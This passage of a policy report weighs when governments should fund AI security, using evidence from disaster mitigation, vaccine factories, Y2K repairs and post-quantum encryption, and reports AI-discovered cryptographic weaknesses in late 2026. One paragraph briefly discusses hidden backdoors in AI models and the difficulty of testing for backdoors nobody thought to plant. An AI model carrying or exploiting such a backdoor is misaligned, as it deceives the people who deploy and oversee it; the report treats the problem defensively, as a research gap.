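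They also tested an emergency reserve. If a clear warning came six months before advanced AI and the fund could spend 10% of its money in that time, its chance of success would be 36% higher in relative terms than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money to spend, it would be 56% higher. A reserve can therefore be very valuable if, as the model assumes, the warning comes and there is something useful to buy.

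The best spending schedule is typically only 5–15% better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital untouched. The model's inputs, about 40 in all, are very rough. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness, because other people might solve the problem without the fund's help.

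*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a similar model, in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% of capital a year, even if advanced AI arrives early. Its author acknowledges that the model is wrong. The rates from these two reasonable models differ by a factor of seven, so neither model is precise enough to set a budget. Governments also cannot apply the percentages directly, because they pay for AI security from taxes and borrowing rather than from an endowment.

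### Richer societies can afford more safety

Economic growth is another reason to spend later. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people become richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and are willing to pay more to stay alive. If the value of an extra dollar falls fast enough, society should move a growing share of its research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applies this idea to threats to humanity and finds that scientists should shift towards safety as the economy grows.

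Economic growth is only a small reason to delay spending by a year. A fairly standard assumption is that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. On that assumption, if the economy grows by 2% a year, giving up a dollar will hurt about 4% less next year than now. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, it would hurt 31% less, which is a serious reason to wait. But an economy growing that fast would probably already contain the AI systems that people are worried about.

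Gan reaches the opposite result. In his baseline, the ratio of computing power for safety to computing power for customers should fall by at least 10% a month while neither is at its limit. He traces the disagreement to three assumptions. In his model, a given loss of services counts equally at every date, whereas in the growth models sacrifices become easier to bear over time. The danger also ends after 18 months, so there is less left to protect as time passes. Finally, growth in computing power does not make later safety research more productive.

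Gan's treatment of sacrifices is more realistic for a budget covering a few years, because taxpayers will not become much richer in that time. His assumption that the danger ends is harder to defend for theft and misuse, which will presumably continue as long as people can profit from them. If some danger continues, his model still favours early spending, but less strongly. The growth models are more useful for planning over decades, and even they support some spending today.

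### How much money a field can absorb

Sometimes a government should wait because the field cannot yet use the money well. A field's *absorptive capacity* is how much money it can use well in a given period with the people, equipment and institutions it has. The best-known test of this limit came when Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After that the budget hardly grew, and inflation reduced what it could buy.

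Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the aftermath of the NIH budget doubling in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). They found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown in funding caused serious problems for researchers. Universities had expanded expecting more money, so more scientists were competing for grants just as growth stopped. About 30% of applications for NIH research grants succeeded during the doubling, but only about 20% did in 2006. Young scientists were especially vulnerable, and the extra billions did not fix the career problems that discouraged people from pursuing science.

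A sudden budget increase can cause a boom in new grants followed by a shortage. Take an agency that spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, with $25 million going to new grants each year. If its budget suddenly doubles, it still owes $75 million on old grants and has $125 million for new ones. The next year it owes $175 million, so only $25 million is left for new grants, and the same is true for two more years. Researchers who trained during the boom would be looking for funding when few new grants were available, even though the agency's budget never fell.

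A sudden increase in spending can also raise pay more than it raises output. Austan Goolsbee, in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), found that federal research spending significantly increased scientists' wages. Most research money pays for salaries, and it takes years to train more scientists. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30–50% too high. If a government doubled its budget for AI specialists and their pay rose by 30%, it would get only 54% more specialists, some of whom would have left safety teams at AI companies.

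This matters more for larger budgets. At the NIH's growth rate of about 15% a year, CAISI would need more than 12 years to get from $15 million to $84 million. There is no good reason for it to grow so slowly, since the equipped centre needs about 150 specialists and Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, already has more than 100 technical staff. But a programme costing tens of billions of dollars a year would need far more experienced people than the field has.

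Money can also build absorptive capacity. Cook and Corlouer note that funders lacked people to assess proposals and good projects that could grow, but could "seed" new projects to make later spending more effective. A government that waits for the field to grow on its own may face the same shortage a few years later. The NIH's experience supports steady increases, with a commitment to sustain them, more than it supports starting late.

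### What a year's delay costs

In an illustrative example, an institute takes two years to build and would then halve the damage from a $10 billion crisis. If no crisis has happened yet, each year carries a 20% chance of one. A government that starts now will have the institute ready for year three, so starting a year late would leave that year unprotected. The chance that the crisis comes in year three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, and the institute would have prevented $5 billion of damage. The expected cost of the delay is therefore $640 million.

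If the institute costs $84 million a year, starting a year late saves about that much, and the other benefits of waiting have to make up the remaining $556 million. The government might use the extra year to design a better institute. The chance of the crisis coming in years four to six is about 25%, so the improved institute would have to prevent about 72% of the damage from a crisis in that period, instead of 50%, to make up the difference. A year of research could conceivably improve the institute that much, because the field is so young. But much of that research would require the kind of staff the institute was going to hire.

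Waiting becomes the better choice if a crisis is much less likely. With a 1% chance of a crisis each year, the delay adds about $49 million in expected damage but saves $84 million. Someone who thinks a serious AI crisis is that unlikely can reasonably want to wait, even if they believe the institute would work.

Computing time is a much better candidate for delay. Suppose the institute will need to run tests in year three that would cost $10 million at today's prices. Buying the computing time now would protect nobody in the meantime. Even if prices fall only 5-fold a year, the low end of the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, the same tests would cost $400,000 after two years. If the institute needs to test the newest models of year three, it will have to pay that year's prices and may save nothing, but it would still have no reason to pay two years early.

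## What disasters and pandemics show about paying in advance

Whether an AI security institute is worth starting this year depends on how much damage it would prevent, and there is no record of past AI crises to estimate that from. Governments have much longer experience of paying in advance for protection against floods, earthquakes and disease. Economists usually report the results as a *benefit-cost ratio*, the losses avoided per unit of money spent. The published ratios for disasters are mostly well above 1, but nearly all of them come from models, because nobody can observe the damage that would have occurred without the protection.

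### Federal grants against natural hazards

*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2017) estimates that $1 of federal grants for disaster mitigation saves $6, which is the best-known American figure. It covers 23 years of grants from three federal agencies. Mitigation means work done before a disaster to reduce the damage, such as buying out houses on flood plains, fitting hurricane shutters and strengthening public buildings.

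The researchers sampled flood-grant projects and used software to estimate future losses with and without each one. In Morgan County, Indiana, for example, buying up flood-prone buildings cost $2.79 million and lowered expected losses from $27.71 million to $1.04 million, a saving of 9.6 times the cost. The table gives the totals from a later edition, the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). The last two columns use different discount rates, the yearly percentages by which future savings count for less than immediate ones.

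| Hazard | Grants, 1993–2016 | Modelled savings | Ratio at 2.2% | Ratio at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | $11.5 billion | $82 billion | 7 | 3 |
| Wind | $13.6 billion | $70 billion | 5 | 5 |
| Earthquake | $2.2 billion | $5.7 billion | 3 | 1.3 |
| Wildfire near homes | $0.06 billion | $0.17 billion | 3 | 1.3 |
| All grants | $27.4 billion | $157.9 billion | 6 | 4 |

More than half of the savings come from flood grants, and the flood estimate is based on just five projects. Their benefit-cost ratios ranged from 1.4 to 12.5, with a simple average of about 7. Dividing the five projects' total benefits by their total costs gives about 5.5, which would lower the ratio for all grants from 6 to about 5.

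Another 43% of the savings, $68 billion, is the value of avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The grants should prevent about 600 deaths, which account for less than $6 billion at the researchers' figure of $9.5 million per life. Nearly all the rest comes from a million non-fatal injuries, valued at an average of around $60,000 each, although perhaps nine in ten would not need hospital treatment. Leaving out casualties lowers the ratio to 3.3.

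The researchers did not discount casualties, which is why the ratio for wind stays at 5 even at a 7% discount rate. Shulman and Thornley discounted future lives at 7% in their estimate for global catastrophes. Doing the same for the grants would give a ratio of just over 2. The grants still look worthwhile under all these assumptions, but a range of 2 to 6 describes the evidence better than a single 6.

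The average is also a poor guide to projects that nobody has funded yet. RAND explains that the disaster agency FEMA can fund a mitigation project only if its forecast benefits at least equal its costs, so weak proposals should drop out before anyone calculates an average. Even so, 15 of the 25 wildfire grants that the institute assessed had estimated benefit-cost ratios below 1, and a minority of very good projects brought the average up to 3. Among earthquake grants, work on electrical substations, hospitals and fire stations averaged 4.5, while work on public administration buildings and similar projects only about broke even. A project's cost had almost no relation to its ratio, so the choice of project seems to matter more than the amount spent.

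An earlier version of the study, from 2005, found a ratio of 4 for FEMA grants. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, people used that number to justify all kinds of mitigation, despite guidance that it applied to only a narrow set. Advocates of AI security spending could easily make the same mistake with the later ratio of 6.

Most of the savings go to residents, businesses and insurers, so it would also be wrong to tell a finance ministry that it will get $6 back. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that the grants save the federal Treasury about $760 million a year. Over 75 years at a 2.2% discount rate, that is worth about $28 billion, so the Treasury roughly recovers the cost of the grants.

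### Savings inferred from county records

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used recorded damage rather than simulations to test whether American counties suffered less disaster damage after receiving more federal preparedness money. This money includes funding for flood control and other mitigation as well as emergency training. They combined federal spending data for counties with a database of property and crop damage from natural disasters between the mid-1980s and 2004. They compared each county with itself at other times and adjusted for nationwide changes from one period to the next.

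Spending 1% more on preparedness over two presidential terms was associated with 0.105% less damage in the following term. Damage averaged $47 billion in the three years before an election, so a 0.105% reduction is worth about $49 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, which works out to savings of about $7.37 per dollar within a single term. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the protection depreciates by 6% a year and discounted later savings at 4%, which brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

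The $15 estimate is very uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. Preparedness money also tends to go to places that have just had a disaster, where damage would probably have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this by including each county's earlier damage, which lowered their estimate by about a fifth, but they could not assign the money to counties at random. They counted only federal money as a cost, although states often have to match it. They also left out deaths and injuries, and including these would raise the benefits.

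They point out that $15 is an average, and that the next project will probably achieve less if governments have already funded the most urgent ones. They still conclude that the United States spends far too little on preparedness, which they blame partly on voters who reward disaster relief but not prevention.

The researchers also looked separately at spending to improve emergency response, such as training for firefighters, and found no clear effect on damage. The estimate is imprecise, and the data cover only property and crop losses, so they would miss any lives that better training saved. Still, the evidence that early spending pays off is better for stronger buildings and flood control than for emergency response.

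### Paying for vaccine factories at risk

Vaccines are a closer parallel to AI security, because much of the benefit of spending early is speed. *At-risk investment* means paying for a vaccine factory before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. Normally a company waits for clinical trial results to avoid building a factory for a product it can't sell. During a pandemic, waiting adds months in which people die and businesses stay closed.

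Suppose a factory takes six months to build, and its vaccine has a 20% chance of passing its trials. If the vaccine passes, the factory could prevent $5 billion of losses a month. Building during the trials instead of after them has a 20% chance of saving $30 billion, so it is worth up to $6 billion, even though four out of five such factories would be useless. The company might sell almost as many doses if it started later, and would receive little of that $6 billion. Glennerster, Che and colleagues note in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often lack sufficient incentives to be fast.

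The American government took this risk in 2020 through Operation Warp Speed. According to OHE (2020), the program chose 14 vaccine candidates from more than 100, narrowed them to five, and invested in manufacturing before the trials had finished. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) conclude that governments in a hurry should fund factories directly, as this program did, and bear most of the risk of failure, while leaving companies some direct incentive to deliver quickly.

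*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated the value of vaccine production capacity by calculating how much lost output, death, and lasting harm to health and education faster vaccination would avoid. A co-author's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), puts the world's capacity for 2021 at 3 billion courses, enough to vaccinate 3 billion people, and values it at $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 a course. Governments had spent perhaps $20 billion on vaccines by then.

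A ratio of 870, from dividing $17.4 trillion by $20 billion, is far too high because companies would have built some of the factories without public money. The summary also suggests that if advance purchases raised capacity from 2 billion courses to 3 billion, they were worth $2.4 trillion, a ratio of 120, but nobody knows how much capacity they added. At $2,400 a course, they would have had to add only about 8 million courses, less than 0.3% of the total, to be worth $20 billion. Even allowing for the team having urged governments to make these purchases, it is hard to find plausible numbers that make them a bad deal.

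The value of extra capacity fell quickly, however. The first 2 billion courses were worth about $7,500 each and the third billion $2,400 each. The team's slides, *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), value further capacity at $600 to $1,000 a course. The value fell partly because factories ordered in 2021 would deliver later, when there was less of the pandemic left to prevent. A government that used the average of $5,800 to decide on its next order would have overestimated the benefit several times over.

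### Preparing for the next pandemic

Paying at risk during a pandemic comes too late to ensure that the world has enough factories when it begins. It took more than two years to make enough Covid-19 vaccine for everyone who wanted it, according to BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022). The paper estimates that the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and nearly $14 trillion in lost output by 2024, and that today's pupils will lose over $10 trillion in future wages because their schooling was disrupted.

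Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate the value of building enough factories and supplies now to vaccinate 70% of the world's population against a new virus within six months. Their programme would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. They expect a net gain of more than $500 billion in today's money, compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing. If the United States ran a programme alone, the expected net gain would be over $60 billion.

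*The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, a set of slides for Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), uses records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate how often pandemics will occur. Severe pandemics are too rare to count reliably, but an earlier analysis of those records found a stable relationship between the number of small epidemics and the number of large ones. Combining the estimated frequencies with estimates of deaths, lost output and lost schooling gives expected losses of over $700 billion a year. The present value of those future losses is nearly $18 trillion.

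Those two figures imply a discount rate of about 4%. At that rate, $5 billion a year forever is worth $125 billion today, so the programme costs about $185 billion in all. A net gain of $500 billion means total benefits of about $685 billion, for a benefit-cost ratio of nearly 4. The programme would prevent only about 4% of the expected losses from pandemics, but those losses are so large that the benefits still far exceed the cost. The ratio is far lower than any calculated for Covid-19 because Glennerster and colleagues count the cost of factories that may stand idle for decades, whereas buyers in 2020 already faced a pandemic.

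### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

These estimates are all forecasts of what preparation could achieve. Covid-19 let researchers check whether countries that looked well prepared did better. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things. In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that neither this index nor a second preparedness score correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most researchers who had published tests of the index by 2022 concluded that it had failed.

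Later work is more favorable to the preparedness score. Well-prepared countries test more people and record more of their deaths, so they look worse in the official figures. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this. Using reported cases and adjusting for national income, it found no link between score and outcome after 100 days. When it used estimates of all infections instead, a 10% higher score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate.

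The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in Britain and the major EU countries, higher scores on the index went with higher death rates early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, compared US states on two indices during 2020 and found mostly no relationship with deaths. The exceptions were one result that linked higher scores to fewer deaths and some early results that linked them to more.

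These findings don't contradict the case for vaccine factories, because the scores measure a broad mixture of institutions and plans rather than how much a country spent. They are evidence against judging a government's readiness for an AI crisis by a checklist of plans and institutions. Rehearsals would be a harder test. Judging an AI security budget by the number of incidents could also be misleading, since better monitoring will at first raise that number.

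### What carries over to AI

The ratios are the part of this evidence that transfers least well to AI. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance each year of an AI incident that does $10 billion of damage, the $84 million CAISI would have to prevent half of the expected loss to achieve a ratio of 6. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be only $100 million a year, and the ratio could not exceed 1.2 even if CAISI prevented all of it. Engineers can use flood records to choose between such probabilities for a river, but for AI the choice depends on forecasts, and experts' forecasts differ by far more than a factor of ten.

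Estimates of the benefits of preparation are uncertain even for well-studied hazards. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated a benefit-cost ratio of 5.3 for building homes and offices to a stricter hurricane standard, but changing the design wind speed by 5 miles an hour moved the ratio to as little as 3.5 or as much as 8. No one can estimate the strength of a future AI-assisted attack anywhere near that precisely.

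Unlike floods and storms, attackers also respond to defences. Suppose criminals using AI break into ten of a country's 100 hospitals each year, and the government makes half of the hospitals impossible to break into. If the criminals chose at random and gave up when they failed, there would be five fewer break-ins. If they moved on to the other 50 hospitals, there would still be ten. In that case, a ratio calculated as if attacks were like storms would include savings the government had not made. But attackers can also be deterred. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attacks stop completely once defences are good enough, so the last improvement before that point can be worth more than one would predict from disaster studies.

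Vaccine capacity has the advantage of being a definite product. Engineers know how to build a factory, and a trial shows whether the vaccine works. Some AI security spending is similar, such as computers for testing, standby contracts with experts, or staff to repair flaws in public software. The argument for paying at risk applies quite well to these. The government knows roughly what it is buying and might not need it, but would lose valuable months by waiting to find out.

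Other parts of AI security, such as a reliable test for hidden backdoors, are still unsolved research problems. Governments could copy Operation Warp Speed by funding several approaches at once. If five approaches each had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one worked. But it would be hard to tell which one had. Researchers can plant backdoors in a model and check whether a test finds them, but this doesn't prove the test would find kinds of backdoor nobody thought to plant. Without evidence as convincing as a clinical trial, a government could spend a lot on the wrong approach and not find out until a crisis.

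Readiness for AI is also relatively expensive to maintain. The yearly cost is about 8% of the initial investment in the vaccine plan by Glennerster and colleagues, but roughly 43–56% for FAS's proposed CAISI+ centre, mainly because experts need salaries every year and their tests go out of date. Capacity that might stand unused for ten years is therefore much worse value in AI than in vaccines, unless the staff do useful work in the meantime. This should be easy to arrange for testers, since companies keep releasing new models to test.

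The vaccine estimates apply almost directly to biological attacks, because the same factories could supply vaccines against an engineered virus. They are based on epidemics since 1600, so they don't account for the possibility that AI will make such attacks easier. If it does, the programme is worth more than Glennerster and colleagues estimated. The programme should be worth several times its cost even if AI never contributes to an outbreak.

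## What computing shows about paying for security in advance

AI models are software, so the history of computing ought to be a closer guide to AI security than floods or vaccines. Programmers have a well-known estimate that a fault costs 10 to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early on. Governments and companies have also paid for two very large repairs in advance, correcting the dates in old programs before the year 2000 and now replacing the encryption that protects the internet.

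### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, first reported the ratio in 1976 and made it famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies to draw a curve on which an error cost about 100 times as much to fix at delivery as at the start of a project. His curve for small projects was much flatter.

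Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind the ratio and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine studies in support, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and several of the others were fictitious examples. Later evidence conflicts. Experts from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects without supplying the data, while a NASA centre found that some non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in one.

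Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For about 47,000 faults, developers had logged when each one entered the project, when someone removed it and how long the removal took. The table shows the median minutes taken to remove a fault. Integration testing checks whether the parts of a program work together, and system testing checks the whole program.

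| Stage at which the fault entered | First review | Integration testing | System testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The only significant increase was in the time taken to fix planning mistakes, which rose from 8 minutes at the first review to 24 minutes when programmers tested individual parts. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, requirements faults took only about three times as long to fix in system testing as at the first review.

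The study is strong evidence against a general law, but weaker evidence about large systems. The typical project had six people and lasted two months, and Boehm's curve was fairly flat for small projects. All the teams also used a method that includes frequent early reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. Fix times varied so much that the study could have missed a modest increase.

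The data also exclude costs after delivery, which are the most important ones for AI security. Suppose engineers need two days to repair a faulty safeguard whether they find it before or after a model's release. If there is a 2% chance that someone uses the fault to do $10 million of damage before the engineers repair it, finding it late costs an extra $200,000 on average, even though the repair costs the same. A government should estimate that damage directly, because multiplying the cost of a repair by 100 does not measure what attackers might do.

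### Design choices that spread

A fault in one program is usually one team's problem, but a basic design choice can be much more expensive to change because other people build on it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of early internet protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data. The protocols' designers did not build in security, and internet users are still dealing with the consequences. Nobody can fix such a protocol alone, because a computer that follows new rules may lose contact with those that still follow the old ones.

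Hendrycks and Mazeika don't put a figure on this cost. They cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, but it is from a 1984 report on buying military aircraft. It also measures decisions rather than money, so it can't show how much an early start would save. Their argument is more convincing for choices that many others will copy, such as how AI agents prove to a website who they are acting for. Replacing a weak method would be cheap this year but very expensive once millions of websites relied on it.

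A choice that later requires an expensive repair may still have been right at the time. The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have confused 2000 with 1900. Computer memory cost about $1 per byte in the early 1960s, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Two more digits would therefore have added about $2 for every date in memory.

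The United States eventually spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs. At 7% interest, $100 billion in 1998 is equivalent to about $9 billion in 1963. Storing years as two digits was therefore a bad choice originally only if it saved less than that, and nobody seems to have added up the savings. It is harder to defend programmers who kept using two digits as memory became cheap, reaching about a million bytes per dollar by 1999.

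### What Y2K cost and what happened

Nobody knows exactly what the world spent on Y2K. On New Year's Day, John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put the total at $200 billion and attributed half of it to the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a research firm's estimate of $320 billion worldwide and a journalist's estimate of $500 billion. The US federal government spent about $8.5 billion, so companies and other organisations paid most of the American bill.

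Early estimates of the cost of Year 2000 repairs were often much too low. In its 1999 report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed old and new estimates for ten large companies. AT&T's had risen from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. The ten estimates together rose from about $2 billion to $3.5 billion. These companies knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, so estimates for AI security could easily be further off.

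When the date came, the failures were minor. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and an American spy satellite system worked less well for a time. Official reports understated the number of problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told an international monitoring centre they had had no problems, although reliable news services had reported many.

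More surprisingly, countries that had spent little also had few problems. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States. On Koskinen's figures, the cost was about $360 per American and $17 per person elsewhere. America's heavier use of computers explains much of that gap, but not all of it. The United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets but accounted for half of the cost, so it spent about three times as much per unit of equipment as the rest of the world.

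The Senate committee offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American software tools and learn from others' mistakes, and they did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices' systems and pushed local suppliers to do the same. Some organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. Others turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

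These explanations support waiting only when a country can rely on someone else to go first. The first United Nations meeting on Y2K took place in December 1998, and Koskinen thought that probably half of the roughly 120 delegations weren't sure why they were there. Most of the countries still got through safely a year later. A small country could likewise wait for AISI or CAISI to publish methods for testing AI, but if every government waited, there would be no methods to copy.

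### Success or waste?

People who worked on Y2K saw the quiet New Year as a success. Bruce McConnell, director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), said that millions of officials and technicians had averted a crisis. The Senate committee also concluded that the spending was justified, based on evidence from 1998 and early 1999 that the danger was real. This evidence is a reasonable defence of the decision to spend, but it does not show that the repairs were worth $100 billion. Slate later complained that the committee had avoided any deep inquiry into whether the effort was a waste.

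Successful prevention and needless spending are hard to tell apart because both end with nothing happening. Suppose someone in 1999 thought there was an even chance that the Y2K bug was dangerous. If it was, a country that had made thorough repairs would have had, say, a 95% chance of a quiet New Year. If it was harmless, a quiet New Year was certain. Seeing a quiet New Year in that country should therefore lower the person's estimate of the chance that the bug was dangerous only from 50% to about 49%.

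A quiet New Year in a country that had done almost nothing is much better evidence. If a dangerous bug would have left that country only a 20% chance of avoiding trouble, the estimated probability that the bug was dangerous should fall from 50% to 17%. If borrowed tools, late repairs and standby staff had raised the country's chance to 70%, the estimate should fall only to 41%. The dispute over Italy and Russia is therefore mostly about how much protection they got without spending much themselves.

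Both sides may be partly right, because the money was spent on many different things. Repairing a bank's payment software may have been essential even if checking every device in its offices was not. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines and equipment, to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 lowered the prediction to 0.001%. Anyone who replaced chips because of the earlier forecast probably wasted money, and could have avoided this by paying for better tests first.

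Some of the $100 billion was also not really an extra cost. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) noted that organisations may have brought forward purchases they would have made anyway. At 7% interest, buying a $1 million computer system two years early adds only about $130,000 to the cost. Many organisations also made their first accurate list of the equipment they owned. The department expected little lasting effect on GDP, but it made that forecast in November 1999, when much of the repair work was already complete, so the forecast is not evidence of what would have happened without the repairs.

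A government can make its security spending easier to judge by collecting evidence as it goes. Y2K engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired program and see what failed. Similarly, an AI testing institute could run a model with a newly discovered flaw on isolated computers and record how much damage it could do there. If five years passed without a serious incident, those records would be much better evidence of whether the spending was worthwhile than the lack of incidents.

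### A replacement for internet encryption

Unlike the people who fixed Y2K, those replacing the internet's encryption have had to start without a fixed deadline. *Public-key cryptography* lets two computers set up a private connection even if they have never communicated before. It also lets a browser check that a website is genuine and a phone check that an update comes from its maker. Widely used versions depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could reverse these calculations.

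No such computer is known to exist, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decode them once they have one. Suppose a hospital needs five years to change its encryption and must keep its patients' records secret for 20 years. To protect them fully, it would have to start 25 years before anyone could break the old encryption. Starting later would still protect new records, but no amount of money could protect records that spies had already copied.

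NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, asked for quantum-resistant methods in December 2016. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 for the first round, and cryptographers then spent years trying to break those 69. In July 2022 NIST chose four methods to standardize, and it published the first three standards in 2024. The process took nearly eight years. Much of that time went to attacks and public comment, which more money could not have sped up much.

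Switching to the new methods is a separate and larger expense. The *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), from the White House budget office (OMB), puts the cost of moving the federal government's priority systems between 2025 and 2035 at about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars, or around $650 million a year. OMB calls this a rough estimate, and it leaves out national security systems, which have separate estimates. A significant part of the cost is for replacing equipment that cannot run the new methods, sometimes because the manufacturer built the old ones into the hardware.

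This preparation was for quantum computers. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarises an American executive order of June 2026 that still gave quantum computers as the reason for hurrying. The order set deadlines for the most valuable federal systems at the end of 2030 and 2031, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. The government had another reason to hurry less than six months after the order.

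### The December 2026 discoveries

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online. Each company had made its discovery independently. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, a software update to the old methods will not remove them. The companies, which had already told the US government, said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the discoveries do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

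The companies have not named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. Asked what was affected, he advised people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common forms of public-key cryptography, Gongora reports in *Digital security*. British officials confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about methods in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. They had not expected it, but it was broadly within the scenarios they had considered.

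Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their research into these weaknesses. The companies appear to be continuing, and argue in their statement that a pause would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their argument is stronger because replacement cryptography already exists. Without it, defenders would have nothing to switch to, and each new weakness would be much more dangerous.

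Governments would be in a far worse position without the early work. If NIST had begun its search in December 2026 and taken as long as before, it would publish its first standards in about 2034. AI might help to find new methods faster, but people trust a method mainly because experts have tried and failed to break it, and that takes time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used AI to seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature method that no one was relying on yet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to new methods.

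This was partly luck. NIST was looking for mathematics that a quantum computer could not easily break, and that mathematics happens not to share the weaknesses that AI has now found. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is nowhere near practical. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes an IBM researcher as saying that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall well short of what it needs. But the work lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*.

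The case is good evidence that preparing for one threat can help against another, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because people naturally remember the preparations that turned out to be useful. Governments can improve the odds by paying for methods based on several kinds of mathematics and for systems that can change methods easily. Such systems need spare memory and processing power, which cost money now but make it possible to switch again later.

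### The unfinished switch

A standard can exist without being widely used. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, began preparing in 2019 and in 2022 turned on quantum-resistant encryption for all the websites it serves. By December 2026, 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare used this encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. But only 18% of the servers hosting the websites supported it, and the certificates that prove a website is genuine still used the old methods.

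Cloudflare changed the encryption first because spies can record a message now and decode it later. A forged certificate is useful only while browsers still accept it, so certificates could wait. This order was sensible when the danger seemed years away, but both jobs are now urgent. In April, after advances in quantum computing suggested that the old methods would fail sooner than expected, Cloudflare (2026) adopted a 2029 deadline for finishing both. It has since moved that deadline to 2027.

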